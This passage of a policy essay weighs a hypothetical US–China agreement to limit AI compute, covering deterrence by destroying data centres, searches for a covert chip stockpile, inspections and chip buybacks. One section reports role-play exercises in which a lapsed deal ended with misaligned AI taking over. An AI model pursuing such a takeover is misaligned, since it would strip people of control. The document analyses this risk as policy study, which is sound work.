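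The technical method is a switch that the rival controls. New American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If officials feared that someone might hack this system, they could instead put data centres where the rival could seize them. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada, near the United States. Kokotajlo expects that staff facing capture would destroy their own chips. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres outside Washington.

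*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A differs in that both sides would agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work in time. The other side would have to detect a violation, decide what it meant and destroy the compute, possibly within days. A country preparing to cheat could disable the switches, get troops ready to defend the sites and keep sending copies of its latest models elsewhere. If Europe also reached the frontier, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy the European data centres that China could reach.

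He worries most that nobody would be willing to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence because it makes each side hold back. With compute destruction, the same fear would stop the honest side from acting, and the cheater could carry on. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, for example, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could leave both sets standing and race.

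Destruction would also leave China further behind, because both countries would keep some chips in storage, beyond each other's reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. The American advantage would grow from less than two to one back to ten to one. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. Companies would fight this far harder than Nvidia fought export controls on its chips, which, as Davidson points out, it successfully lobbied the American government to remove.

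Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be, so that governments do not destroy data centres over a tariff. He expects them to act if they believe a rival is about to overpower them. He also concedes that a new American president might declare superintelligence safe and go ahead with it, and that other governments might decide it is probably fine and not worth wrecking their economies to prevent. He argues that this would still be better than today's race, since researchers would have had several more years to work on safety. He worries most that regulators will misjudge what is dangerous.

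The critic who asked about the Cuban Missile Crisis adds that a nuclear launch shows up on radar, whereas a dangerous AI experiment might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying both sides' compute even if nobody had cheated. Friedman adds that a false alarm could prompt an attack. A state that believes it is about to lose its data centres has a reason to strike first, because data centres, unlike nuclear submarines, could not survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

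To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would be very dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is with missing chips.

The arrangement would be little use against the covert project. China would have diverted those chips before the deal, so they would have no American switch, and they would be under a dam in China instead of in a data centre in Canada. The United States could threaten to destroy China's declared data centres as a punishment, but it would lose its own if it did so. At a 36 per cent chance of cheating, the threat would not be very credible. If both sides did destroy their new compute, the hidden stock would survive and make up a larger share of the compute that remained.

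It also makes leaving a worse option. A president who leaves the deal over missing chips has to expect either the destruction of America's new data centres or, if nobody carries out that threat, a race with all the extra compute still running. Both outcomes get worse as the economy grows more dependent on AI.

### Building fewer chips

Davidson leans towards a version of the deal that stops new data centres and chip factories and lets software improve slowly instead. If that deal collapsed, a race would begin with much less compute, and building more would take time. He also argues that this version keeps more options open, because governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy vast data centres they have already built.

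This has a serious drawback for a government worried about diversion, because if progress came from software, more of it would leak to the hidden project. Davidson suggests better security, algorithms that only help very large projects, and software so closely matched to legal chips that it runs badly on hidden ones. Researchers would have to show that these measures work before anyone relied on them.

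Kokotajlo calls the proposal reasonable and would be happy with it, but he still prefers more chips, partly because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra compute could also allow safer but less efficient AI designs. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, a growing stock of chips could provide it within a year or two.

The choice between the two versions depends partly on which danger is larger. If inspectors could rule out all but small hidden stocks, slower chip growth would look better, because leaks would matter less. If they could not, Plan A's approach would do more to hold back a covert project, but a collapse of the deal would be more dangerous.

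### How likely is a collapse anyway?

The deal could fail even if the suspicious party stays in it. The plan's 48 per cent risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years is equivalent to about 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Over a two-year search for the covert project, that risk would be about 12 per cent.

Astral Codex Ten gives two contrasting precedents. The START treaties lasted for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Neither ended because someone uncovered secret cheating. Russia announced its suspension openly, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States left the Iran deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits.

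Kokotajlo's team has seen something similar in role-playing exercises. About ten of them began with the United States and China agreeing to pursue something like Plan A. In roughly two of those, the deal restricted compute but did little for safety research, a new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. The outcomes depend heavily on who plays, so they are weak evidence about probabilities, but they show how a deal could fail without a covert project.

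The worked example put the loss from leaving at 40 on the assumption that the deal would otherwise survive. If the deal has a 48 per cent chance of collapsing later anyway, the loss from leaving now is smaller. How much smaller depends on whether a later collapse would be better or worse than an immediate one.

| Cost of a later collapse | Leaving now is the best choice above |
|---|---|
| 20 (safety research has halved the harm) | 47% |
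| 40 (same as leaving now) | 31% |
| 80 (dry tinder has doubled the harm) | 2% |

In the last row, the United States should leave on the slightest suspicion, and it would have had little reason to sign the deal. At a 36 per cent chance of cheating, tightening remains the best choice only if a later collapse would do at least about 15 per cent less harm than an immediate one. Waiting may therefore be worth the risk if the two countries use the time to learn how to make AI safe, but probably not if they mainly build data centres.

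The table somewhat overstates the case for leaving, because the 48 per cent includes deals that are seriously impaired but still useful. If full collapse accounted for only half of that figure, the threshold in the middle row would rise from 31 to 47 per cent. The estimate also depends partly on how governments respond to suspicion. If Washington and Beijing each decided to leave at 31 per cent because they expected the other to leave eventually, they would make collapse much more likely.

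## Can better intelligence and inspection settle the question?

A government that tightens the deal needs to know where to look. If China has a covert project, better intelligence could prove it, and a project as big as the one under the dam would be hard to hide from a determined search. If China has no such project, searching can't fully prove that, but it can reduce suspicion to a tolerable level.

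### How small a site can searchers find?

MIRI's draft agreement contains the most specific published estimates of how easily data centres of different sizes could be found. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

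For sites too small for foreign intelligence to detect, the draft relies on domestic authorities. A government can make companies report their chips, demand sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. These powers work well against a company that is hiding chips from Beijing, but are much less useful if Beijing is hiding the chips itself, because the officials best placed to find them would work for the government that hid them. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections to address it.

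They also rate how useful each tool would be to one country checking on another:

| Tool | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | – |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | – | – |
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |
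| Interviews and human sources | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Monitoring the black market | – | Very | Very | Very |
| Location tracking through chip software | – | – | – | Somewhat |

These are judgements, since nobody has tested the tools on a hidden AI data centre. They also assume that inspectors can get in, which is often the hard part.

Even an honest country would take a long time to register its small clusters. Under the treaty text, states have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100e, but according to an appendix, the smallest ones would probably take about two years. American officials should therefore expect gaps at first and should not treat them as strong evidence of cheating. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape the whole system, and the top of that range is as large as the covert project in Plan A.

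### Looking for the building

Satellite images are a cheap place to start because the United States already has the satellites, and it does not need China's permission to use them. Analysts can look for large substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 350 megawatts must shed about 350 megawatts of heat. But analysts can't tell from an image what the chips are computing, and they can't always distinguish a data centre from other industrial sites that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. MIRI's draft would forbid deliberate concealment from this kind of monitoring, as the ABM Treaty did.

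Electricity records can narrow the search. They are less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments may be willing to share them. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting any site with unusually high consumption, and even inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. This would take many inspectors but no new technology.

Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, and its suppliers keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists suppliers' public statements and private documents among the sources that could reveal a hidden site. A large order for cooling equipment that matches no declared data centre would be worth investigating.

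Investigators can then follow the payments to find out who placed the order. American authorities can demand records from American banks and companies, but not from a Chinese state firm buying from another Chinese firm. Financial tracing is therefore most useful for the part of a purchase made outside China, and it is slow. Even with the full powers of an American criminal investigation, prosecutors in the Super Micro case explicitly traced only about a fifth of the alleged shipments to China.

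Public information alone misses most AI supercomputer capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public records covering 2019 to 2025 to compile a dataset of more than 500 systems, but estimates that these account for only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Most of the missing capacity was presumably legal but unpublicised. An intelligence agency would find more, but it would have to sort through many ordinary data centres before it could call one suspicious.

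### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain because they doubt that searches can be relied on to find a covert data centre. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a single large building may become a less reliable sign of a large project. Chips are more closely tied to the activity that the deal restricts, and only a few companies operate at the main stages of their supply chain.

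Epoch AI could name the owners of nearly four-fifths of the world's frontier AI chips, a far larger share than researchers found by looking for supercomputers. The two figures come from different years and measure different things, but the gap is large. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, but investigators can then ask the owner.

Tracking works best when it starts at the factory. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin with the production of memory and processors and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each chip was in a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would also require companies that buy AI chips to register, accept inspections and get government permission before reselling them.

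Auditing factories requires people and access more than new technology. The INF Treaty let countries station inspectors outside certain missile plants for thirteen years to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, sometimes with X-rays. Chips are harder to check because nobody can tell what one does by looking at it. Inspectors would have to count components at each stage of production and make sure defective ones were destroyed.

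These audits would keep new chips out of a hidden stock, but they would not find chips that had left the factory years earlier. If China diverted its 500,000 H100e before the deal, the audits would mainly help by preventing China from replacing those chips as they wore out.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the time each reply took would set a maximum distance from that server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can establish the chip's general location without revealing the exact building.

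This only works if nobody can tamper with the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better security first. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state working in secret, though weaker versions might be ready within months. In November 2025, they were not aware of significant progress since that estimate. Older chips would need an update or an added device, and chips already hidden would get neither. But if a registered chip stopped reporting, inspectors would know which one to look for.

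### Asking the people who would know

A large covert project would need electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and AI researchers. The researchers are the easiest group to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Their draft agreement would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The United States similarly has resident government inspectors at its nuclear power plants.

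Jobs can also be an incentive. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. A similar programme for AI researchers would give them a reason to stay in touch and make an unexplained disappearance easier to notice. But foreign officials would also keep files on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

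Interviews can expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but people who fear their own government may not speak freely. MIRI's draft would allow a researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which could make the researcher less candid. Baker and colleagues mention a verification office that hires citizens of third countries to ask the questions. Chinese researchers might trust these interviewers more than American ones, but having a Chinese official in the room would still discourage them from speaking freely.

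Whistleblowers can volunteer information that nobody thought to ask about. MIRI's draft would offer them anonymous channels, asylum for their families and safe travel, and would treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection. The asylum offer has some precedent in a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 useful defectors a year with their immediate families.

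A whistleblower programme needs little technology and could start almost at once, but nobody can say how well it would work against a loyal and closely watched workforce. It may also become less effective as AI improves. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. A covert project that used AI to do its research would employ fewer people who could change their minds and talk, though it would still need people to build and maintain the site.

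### Do the tools add up?

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six layers. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide largely independent evidence, so that a failure in one does not make the others unreliable.

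Baker and colleagues at RAND and Scher and Thiergart agree that the technical methods need years of work, and that methods based on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

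They also start from different problems. Much of the RAND paper covers how to check what known chips are doing, while Scher and Thiergart begin by asking where the chips are. The second problem is the urgent one when diversion is suspected. A sensor in a declared data centre can show that the chips there are doing legal work, but it provides little information about chips that never arrived. Baker and colleagues also aim to rule out hidden data centres, but they treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers. MIRI's draft rates the images as very useful for finding big sites. Both could be right, since an image can show inspectors where to go without proving what is inside.

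An American government looking for the covert project in the next year or two would therefore depend mostly on intelligence, supply-chain records and people willing to talk. It would probably need to get inside the site to prove what it had learned.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors inside a building would have little doubt about whether it is a large data centre, because server racks and heavy cooling equipment are easy to recognise. They can also count the chips. A challenge inspection needs no new technology and costs little compared with the value of the chips inspectors might find.

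Under MIRI's draft, a state can request an inspection by giving the Executive Council credible information about dangerous AI activity. The council at first consists of the United States and China. If it agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

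Twenty-four hours is short enough, because moving the servers under the dam would take several hundred lorries, and they could not leave a watched site unnoticed.

The council is the weak point because it decides by consensus, which would let China veto an inspection of its own dam. Blocking an inspection is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, because the convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. An AI deal could similarly make inspections automatic within the annual limit, but the United States would then have to open its own sites on the same terms.

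Even an automatic right to inspect may go unused. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of breaking the treaty. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. A yearly quota of inspections could help if both sides were expected to use it, because an inspection would then be routine rather than a public accusation.

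### Why a find counts for more than an empty search

Finding 500,000 undeclared H100e under a dam would prove a breach, even if Beijing blamed a company for it. If inspectors find only turbines, they have learned only about that dam, and how far this should lower the probability of a covert project depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

Suppose American officials put the chance of a covert project at 18 per cent, as they did after the unsuccessful search in the earlier example. They think that if the project exists, there is an even chance it is at the dam, so an inspection there has a 9 per cent chance of finding it. If the inspectors find nothing, the officials should lower their estimate to about 10 per cent.

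Now suppose they have no lead, only 200 sites that seem equally likely. Twenty inspections, the full annual quota, would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a project if one existed. If all twenty found nothing, the estimate would fall only from 18 to 16.5 per cent. One good tip about the dam is worth far more than a year of inspections without a tip, so intelligence and inspection work much better together than alone.

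Combining different methods also helps. If three independent searches each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a real project and all found nothing, the estimate would fall from the initial 18 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If a fifth of possible projects were of a kind that all three methods would miss, it would fall only to about 5.2 per cent.

Both figures are above zero but below 7 per cent, the point at which further tightening stopped being worthwhile in the earlier model of the president's choice. A government can have good reason to stop looking even if it hasn't proved that no chips were diverted.

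### What a search can cost

Intelligence often reveals its source. If only six people attended a meeting, quoting one of them could get an informant killed. American officials withheld most of their evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile for years, which protected their sources but made it harder to persuade allies.

MIRI's procedure makes this problem worse. To get an inspection, the United States would have to present its information to a council on which China has half the seats. To protect an informant, it could rely on evidence that is safe to share, such as a commercial satellite image, or include the suspicious site in a longer list. But a longer list would use up the quota quickly, and a government might reasonably decide not to ask at all if its informant's life was at risk.

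Inspections can also expose the host's secrets. The draft tells inspectors to report only what matters for the agreement, but they can't forget what else they have seen, so even an honest government could refuse an inspection. China, for example, might worry about showing foreigners the layout of a military site or the weak points of a dam that supplies millions of people.

Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could be presumed to indicate a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. The second rule seems better here because it would give the United States something definite to respond to without treating a refusal as proof of hidden chips. How suspicious a refusal is would depend on the site. Refusing access to an ordinary power station is harder to explain innocently than refusing access to a missile base, and it is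 more suspicious still if the host also rejects a limited visit with sensitive equipment covered.

### Could lie detectors settle it later?

Plan A relies partly on lie detectors and on checks that protect private data to rule out a covert project by 2040. The two technologies serve different purposes, and the checks are much closer to being ready.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes privacy-preserving checks in which one country runs an agreed program on its own secret data and shows the other only the result. Cryptography lets the other country confirm that the right program ran on the right data. China could use such a check to show that a training run had stayed within the agreed limit, without handing over the model or its training data.

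At a declared data centre, the host would first state what its chips had done. Monitoring devices would record enough to test that statement, and a small, secure group of computers that both sides trusted would rerun a sample of the work. If the results matched and the declared tasks accounted for the chips' total running time, little computing time would be left for a secret project on those machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One version of these checks would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

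These methods could rule out a covert project inside the declared data centres, and perhaps inside some military ones, but not at an undeclared site. An AI inspector might eventually reveal more. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine a country's sensitive information, answer a narrow question, such as whether the country had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. If China let such a system search its government's records, the answer would be far more informative than a power-meter reading, but the United States would still need to know that the records were complete.

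Inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any hidden sites, but no lie detector is reliable enough to check their answers. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening government employees for security risks. Even a much better test would produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people, it would flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest officials interviewed. Retesting could clear them only if the errors were random, rather than caused by something persistent such as a nervous temperament. Officials who knew nothing about a hidden project could also truthfully deny it and pass, so the test would be most useful on the few people who would have had to know about it.

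A dependable lie detector would also be dangerous in other ways. Baker and colleagues leave it off their list of research priorities because governments could easily abuse it. A state could use it on dissidents, or on its own staff to find potential whistleblowers. That might weaken whistleblowing, one of the few methods available now.

Timing is a further problem for Plan A, because the larger and more dangerous projects could finish before a lie detector is available to rule them out. In the toy model used earlier, a project that started in 2030 with 500,000 H100e would reach TED-AI in about 2041, so a lie detector that arrived in 2036 would still be useful. But a project with 1.5 million H100e would reach TED-AI in about 2035, and one with 2.8 million in about 2033.

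The paper's confident claim about 2040 may still be justified, since ten years of ordinary intelligence work would probably reveal a great deal about a project this large. But a president in 2030 should plan as if lie detection will not be available.

### What American agencies have been asked to build

Some of the necessary work could begin without a deal because it has other uses. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. It also recommended that the Commerce Department work more closely with intelligence officials to enforce export controls. Both proposals were aimed at smuggling, but measures that make chips harder to smuggle also make them harder to divert from a treaty count.

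IFP's 2026 report goes much further, recommending that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to find large stocks of foreign compute and learn how their owners use them. The agencies would combine human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply-chain records. IFP compares this to how American agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. It argues that a deal might come before the technical checks are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of confirming that the other side was complying.

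IFP also wants a single organisation for intelligence on Chinese technology, with staff from several agencies in one place. Its analysts would have access to all the raw reporting on the subject, including intercepts and reports from human sources. This might help them link a missing shipment, an unexplained power load and a researcher's disappearance to the same province. More people would also see sensitive material, which increases the risk to sources. IFP proposes that the White House create the organisation through a classified memorandum, so outsiders might not learn whether the White House had agreed.

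For the technical checks, IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry that would fund prototypes, run competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. In one competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their computers, then win prizes for breaking their agreements undetected or proving that a rival had. The competition would give governments their first realistic evidence of how often the tools fail. The test machines would be cheap by the standards of AI. The report suggests an ideal group of them might cost tens of millions of dollars, when a single advanced rack can cost more than $3 million.

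Technical AI verification is a small field with little funding. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches, plus an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work. By comparison, the 500,000 H100s under the dam would cost $20 billion at $40,000 a chip.

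## Would buying back chips work?

Even if inspectors find nothing, some chips will still be unaccounted for, and many of these probably belong to people who would sell them. A buyback could account for some of the missing chips and leave fewer for a covert project to acquire, though it would not recover those already in a hidden data centre, such as one under a dam.

### How the offer would work

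The simplest arrangement is for each government to buy chips on its own territory, with the other side's inspectors at the collection points. American officials buying chips in Shenzhen would look like spies, and most holders would stay away. The inspectors are needed because Beijing, if it ran the Chinese scheme alone, could report chips as destroyed and send them to the dam.

Money alone would not bring chip holders forward. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions. The owner on paper may therefore be a small firm that rents the chips to a larger one, and both would want protection. Washington would have to promise not to punish them for past breaches of export controls, and Beijing not to punish them for missing the census. In return, sellers should have to disclose where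 they got the chips and who else bought from the same supplier, because one broker's customer list could be more useful to American intelligence than the chips themselves.

Working chips should go to declared data centres, since destroying them would waste a lot of money. In mid-October, actual H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that rate, an H100 rented out all year earns about $24,000 before costs, close to its second-hand price. An owner who can register a chip under an amnesty and keep renting it out has little reason to sell. For such owners, free registration and help with moving the hardware would achieve as much as a purchase, for much less money.

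MIRI's draft agreement relies on compulsion rather than buybacks. It bans clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so the owner of a larger cluster has to move it or break it up. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary submission would reassure either side enough, because some holders will refuse and each government will assume that the other is hiding chips. They list costs to industry among the agreement's drawbacks, but their main text doesn't set a price for chips or describe how owners would be compensated. In the United States, the question of compensation would probably reach the courts, since the Constitution requires it when the government takes private property. A rule that only made owners move their chips would be easier to defend in court than one that confiscated them.

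The 16-chip limit also leaves small clusters legal. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. It would take 31,250 such clusters to match the stock under the dam. Nobody could quietly gather that many in a month, but a state with front companies might gather a good part of them over several years. A buyback aimed at clusters below the limit would therefore cover chips that the compulsory rule does not.

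### Who would sell, and who would not

Private owners of unregistered chips are the easiest sellers to reach. Many would be universities and companies that bought restricted hardware to use it, and they could no longer rent the chips out openly once the deal made unregistered use risky.

Resellers hold chips only to sell them, so they would respond quickly to a good price. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips had gone on sale after a new American rule on remote access. One Shenzhen vendor claimed to sell to Russians and Iranians too. So a change in the rules can bring hidden stock onto the market within weeks, but a buyback would have to outbid other buyers.

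The trade already has the intermediaries a buyer would need. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers inside China. There are now also organised marketplaces for legal second-hand chips. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. An order for 500,000 would be far larger and would push up the price as it was filled.

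A government running a covert project would not sell at any plausible price. It took the chips for what they could produce, and $13 billion is less than 0.1% of China's annual GDP. Selling would also reveal to inspectors that the chips existed. Beijing might still hand over some worn-out hardware to appear cooperative, so high participation by state-owned firms should not reassure Washington much.

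If China's leaders changed their minds about a covert project and wanted to close it, an amnesty with few questions about the original buyer would let them return the chips through a company without admitting anything. This is a reason to keep the offer open to state bodies, even though none may ever use it.

A buyback helps the count mainly because returned chips are no longer missing. Suppose a census leaves 2 million H100e unaccounted for, and a buyback then recovers or accounts for 80 per cent of those that are missing for innocent reasons. If China has hidden none, 400,000 remain missing. If it has hidden 500,000, the buyback reduces the other 1.5 million to 300,000, so 800,000 remain missing in total. Hidden chips then make up well over half of the missing total, up from a quarter before the buyback.

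An honest China with a turnout of 60 per cent would also leave 800,000 chips missing. Officials therefore need to estimate what turnout to expect. They could do this by checking how many chips came in from holders they had already identified by other means, or by running the same scheme in the United States. They should also pay a small bounty for dead chips, because a chip that someone threw away in 2027 looks the same in the records as a diverted one. At $500 each, a million dead chips would cost $500 million.

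### What earlier buybacks recovered

The largest purchase of weapons material in history was from a willing seller. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Deliveries ran from 1995 to 2013, and Russia earned about $17 billion. But Russia sold only what it considered surplus, and independent estimates still put its stock at more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

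Project Sapphire was much smaller and faster. In 1993 Kazakh officials told the American embassy about roughly 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium left over from the Soviet Union at a poorly protected metal plant. That was enough for about two dozen bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms each. American experts visited the plant in early 1994. That October and November an American team packed up the uranium and flew it to Tennessee, and Kazakhstan received money and aid worth tens of millions of dollars. The operation covered only that site. Plutonium from Soviet experiments, enough for a dozen or more bombs, remained in tunnels at the former Semipalatinsk test site, and Kazakh, Russian and American teams didn't finish securing it until 2012.

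Both governments had decided they did not need the uranium before anyone paid for it. The Afghan case is closer to the problem of loose chips. During the 1980s the CIA gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet withdrawal it tried to buy back the unused ones. According to Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars*, Congress provided about $65 million, and the agency paid between $80,000 and $150,000 for each missile, several times what some of them had cost. It recovered some, though there is no reliable public count, and around 600 were still missing in 1996. Iran had acquired roughly 100. When a CIA officer asked the Taliban to sell theirs, they refused because they thought they might need them against Iran.

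Commanders who wanted money sold their missiles to the CIA, but a movement that expected a war kept its missiles. Chip holders would probably split in the same way, and those who refused to sell would matter most. The missile buyback was still worthwhile, because each missile the CIA bought was one fewer for Iran or a terrorist group to acquire.

Australia's gun buyback shows how compulsion can strengthen such a programme. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australian governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought about 650,000 firearms, perhaps a fifth of the guns in the country, for more than A$300 million in compensation. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill later estimated that the buyback had cut firearm suicides by close to 80 per cent, but other researchers found no clear break from an existing decline.

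Many owners did not comply. Two decades later, Australian authorities estimated that the country still had around 260,000 illicit firearms, and a three-month amnesty in 2017 brought in another 57,000. Legal imports had also replaced the guns the government destroyed, mostly with less dangerous types, so the country again had about as many guns as before 1996. Australia got its results by combining payment with a ban and a licensing system. A chip buyback would need the same combination, since an owner who can lawfully keep an unregistered cluster can wait for a better offer.

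### What 500,000 chips would cost

Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the front page of an online exchange for AI chips, shows an H100 at $25,860. Stoa labels its sample quotes illustrative, so this price is a rough guide. At that price, 500,000 H100s would cost $12.9 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI projects that the United States will spend an average of around $230 billion a year on AI hardware.

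| Price paid | Per H100e | 500,000 H100e | Share of $230 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoa's price for an H100 | $25,860 | $12.9 billion | 5.6% |
| Twice that price | $51,720 | $25.9 billion | 11.2% |
| B300 servers at Chinese prices | about $54,000 | about $27 billion | about 12% |

The last row shows that doubling the price may only match what chips sell for in China. The Standard puts the Chinese price of a B300 server at about $1 million, nearly double what it had been. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on Nvidia's ratings, so the price is roughly $54,000 per H100e. Semafor attributes the rise to a smuggling crackdown that dried up black-market supply. Stricter enforcement therefore makes a buyback more expensive, at least until the deal makes unregistered chips hard to use.

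Both governments could afford these sums. But $12.9 billion would buy 500,000 chips from whoever is willing to sell, and a covert project might not have obtained any of those chips anyway. If the loose stock were 2 million H100e, buying all of it at Stoa's price would cost about $52 billion, and the last sellers would hold out for more.

Chips are cheapest to secure while they are still in one place. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory, so this stockpile exceeded the stock under the dam. Buying it at Stoa's H200 price of $33,850 would cost about $20 billion. Registering the chips while they were still in storage would cost almost nothing, and inspectors could then track them to their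 new owners.

### How sellers could exploit the scheme

The buyback's pricing would determine which chips owners sold. A flat price per AI chip would attract old chips, while a flat price per unit of computing power would attract new ones, because newer chips offer more computing power for the money. The table compares both schemes with Stoa's resale prices.

| Chip | Speed in H100e | Resale price | Offer at $25,860 per chip | Offer at $25,860 per H100e |
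|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | $9,490 | $25,860 | about $8,300 |
| H100 | 1 | $25,860 | $25,860 | $25,860 |
| H200 | 1 | $33,850 | $25,860 | $25,860 |
| B200 | 2.3 | $43,860 | $25,860 | about $59,500 |

Under the flat price per chip, anyone with both A100s and B200s would sell the A100s at nearly three times their value and keep the B200s. Paying by computing power fixes this, but it offers about $15,600 more than the market for a B200, so traders would buy B200s elsewhere and resell them to the scheme. It also gives H200 owners no reason to sell. A workable remedy is for officials to set a separate price for each model, slightly above its market price, and revise it every few weeks.

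A generous price would also reward smuggling. If the scheme paid $51,720 for an H100 that costs $40,000 new, a trader could make almost 30 per cent by buying one and handing it straight in. Even the expectation of a buyback might lead speculators to hoard chips during the negotiations, when diversion is easiest. Governments should therefore keep the price secret until the census has begun, and accept only chips that left the factory before a date that has already passed. Nvidia's sales records could settle most disputes about a chip's age.

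Sellers might also cheat on what they deliver. GamersNexus found Chinese repair shops that salvage valuable components from dead circuit boards and modify them by hand. These shops do legitimate work, but the same skills would let a seller hand over a board that looks intact but lacks its processor. Inspectors would have to test each working chip and open a sample of the dead ones. They should record the identity of the processor as well as the number on the board, or a seller could turn in the same chip twice.

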